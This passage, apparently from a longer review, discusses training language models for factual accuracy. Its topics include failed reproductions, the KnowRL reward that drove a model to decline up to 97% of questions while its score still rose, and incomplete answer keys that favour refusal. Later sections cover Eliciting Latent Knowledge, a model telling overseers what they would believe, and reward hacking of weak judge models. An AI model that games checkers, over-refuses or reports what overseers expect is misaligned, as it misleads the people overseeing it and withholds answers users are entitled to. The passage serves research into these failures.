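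### What happened when others repeated the training

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues reported that they could not fully reproduce the published results of any of five methods for training models to be factually accurate. The five included the three-part reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, but not the other two rewards described above. When the researchers applied each method to Llama 3.1 8B and used the same tests, they found almost no significant improvement over the original model. The main exception was a gain of 1.7 points for the three-part reward on biographies, after they removed irrelevant claims from the count.

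That is weak evidence against the three-part reward itself, because the rerun used only about a tenth of the original training steps. Amatya and colleagues also object that the reward gives credit for supported but irrelevant claims, which they found in 36% of the trained model's biographies. However, that was the lowest share among the methods that still produced long biographies, so the reward may not have caused the irrelevance.

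Another of the five, KnowRL, shows how a reward can teach a model to decline questions. The reward is +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining. An answer with probability *p* of being correct scores 3*p* − 1 on average, so declining scores higher whenever *p* is below two-thirds. The model ended up declining at least 97% of the questions in all four runs that departed from the paper's recipe, but only 0.2% in the run that followed it.

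The model that KnowRL's developers released also refused far more often after training. On 500 short factual questions, its refusal rate rose from 10% to 93%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Its published score still rose because the score leaves out refusals. Nine correct answers out of 449 attempts is 2.0%, and two out of 35 is 5.7%.

An incomplete answer key makes refusal even more attractive. If the key accepts only a share *c* of correct answers, an attempt beats a refusal only when *pc* exceeds two thirds. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the key must therefore accept more than 70% of its correct answers. Some of the outdated keys described earlier would accept fewer than that on questions about changing facts. A model with current knowledge would then score higher by declining than by giving the current answer, and higher still by giving the old one.

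Amatya and colleagues also had two people check 300 of VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed with each other, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If VeriScore accepted half of these claims and rejected half, as it did in the full sample, its false rejection rate was about 27% and its false acceptance rate about 4%. That gives a *J* of 0.69, which would be quite good if the errors were random. But VeriScore may repeatedly reject the same kinds of true claims when it is used to reward a model.

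The results also depend on the model. In May 2026, *Only Say What You Know* tested a VeriScore reward and the binary reward on several models, using a score that combines precision and recall. Qwen3-8B's score barely changed, from 65.6 to 65.2 with the VeriScore reward and 65.8 with the binary reward. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 61.5 to about 68 with both. The Qwen3-8B result doesn't necessarily contradict Chen, Asai and colleagues, who counted only the share of false claims, because a shorter answer can gain precision but lose recall, leaving the combined score about the same.

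The same paper proposes training a model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to base its answer on the reliable steps. This raised Qwen3-8B's score to 69.1, and to 70.6 after it learned further from a larger model. The labels again come from VeriScore, so a step that contains a true but unsupported claim counts against the model. The model's final answers became 63% shorter, and the published scores can't show how much of the missing text was true.

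### Reporting what the overseer would believe

A model that learns to answer 1973 for the library may have replaced the date in its stored knowledge, or it may still have the right date stored and have learned that the checker accepts 1973. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu examined the second possibility in their 2021 report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and places a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI's predictions account for the theft, but the people see nothing wrong.

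Suppose the developers train the system to answer questions about the diamond, using answers that people give after watching the video. The system could learn to report what it knows, or it could learn to predict what a person watching would believe. Whenever people judge correctly, the two strategies give the same answer and earn the same reward. When the camera has fooled people, an honest answer earns less than a prediction of their belief, even though this is when they most need honesty. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many changes to the training and described a way in which each might fail. They wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so these failures don't show that ordinary training will produce a model that predicts people's beliefs instead of reporting what it knows.

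In a related experiment, published in December 2023 as *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. The larger model consistently did better than the small one, so it had not simply learned to reproduce the labels. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the small model and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. It recovered more when the training also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels.

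This is encouraging for training on flawed references, because the truth may be easier for a capable model to learn than an arbitrary set of errors. But the gains were much smaller when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Burns and colleagues also warn that human errors may be easier to copy than a small model's. A large model is trained on a great deal of human writing, so it may be able to predict what people wrongly believe. It may also be able to predict Wikipedia's errors, since most models are trained on Wikipedia.

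Reinforcement learning may be riskier than training on fixed labels, because the model can keep trying answers until it finds some that the checker wrongly accepts. When Plesner and colleagues replaced program tests with the verdicts of a 4-billion-parameter model, the reward kept rising while the 8-billion-parameter model they were training got worse. Its performance peaked at 0.704, compared with 0.871 when a 30-billion-parameter model gave the verdicts. Gupta and Joshi found a similar pattern in medicine, where a judge model scored answers against a list of criteria. Of the criteria that a weak judge newly credited during training, the share credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%, while a strong judge showed no such trend.

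Other procedures may let a weak overseer do better. Peer prediction with a very small scorer recovered most of the accuracy a model had lost through deceptive training, and adding a critic to debate training delayed exploitation of a weaker judge. Neither experiment tested a reference that is wrong in the same way every time.

A developer can test whether training teaches a model to match the reference even where the reference is wrong. Before training, the developer plants false entries in the reference about facts the model already gets right. If the model repeats the planted errors afterwards, the answer is yes. The developer still won't know whether the model has forgotten the true answers or has only stopped giving them.
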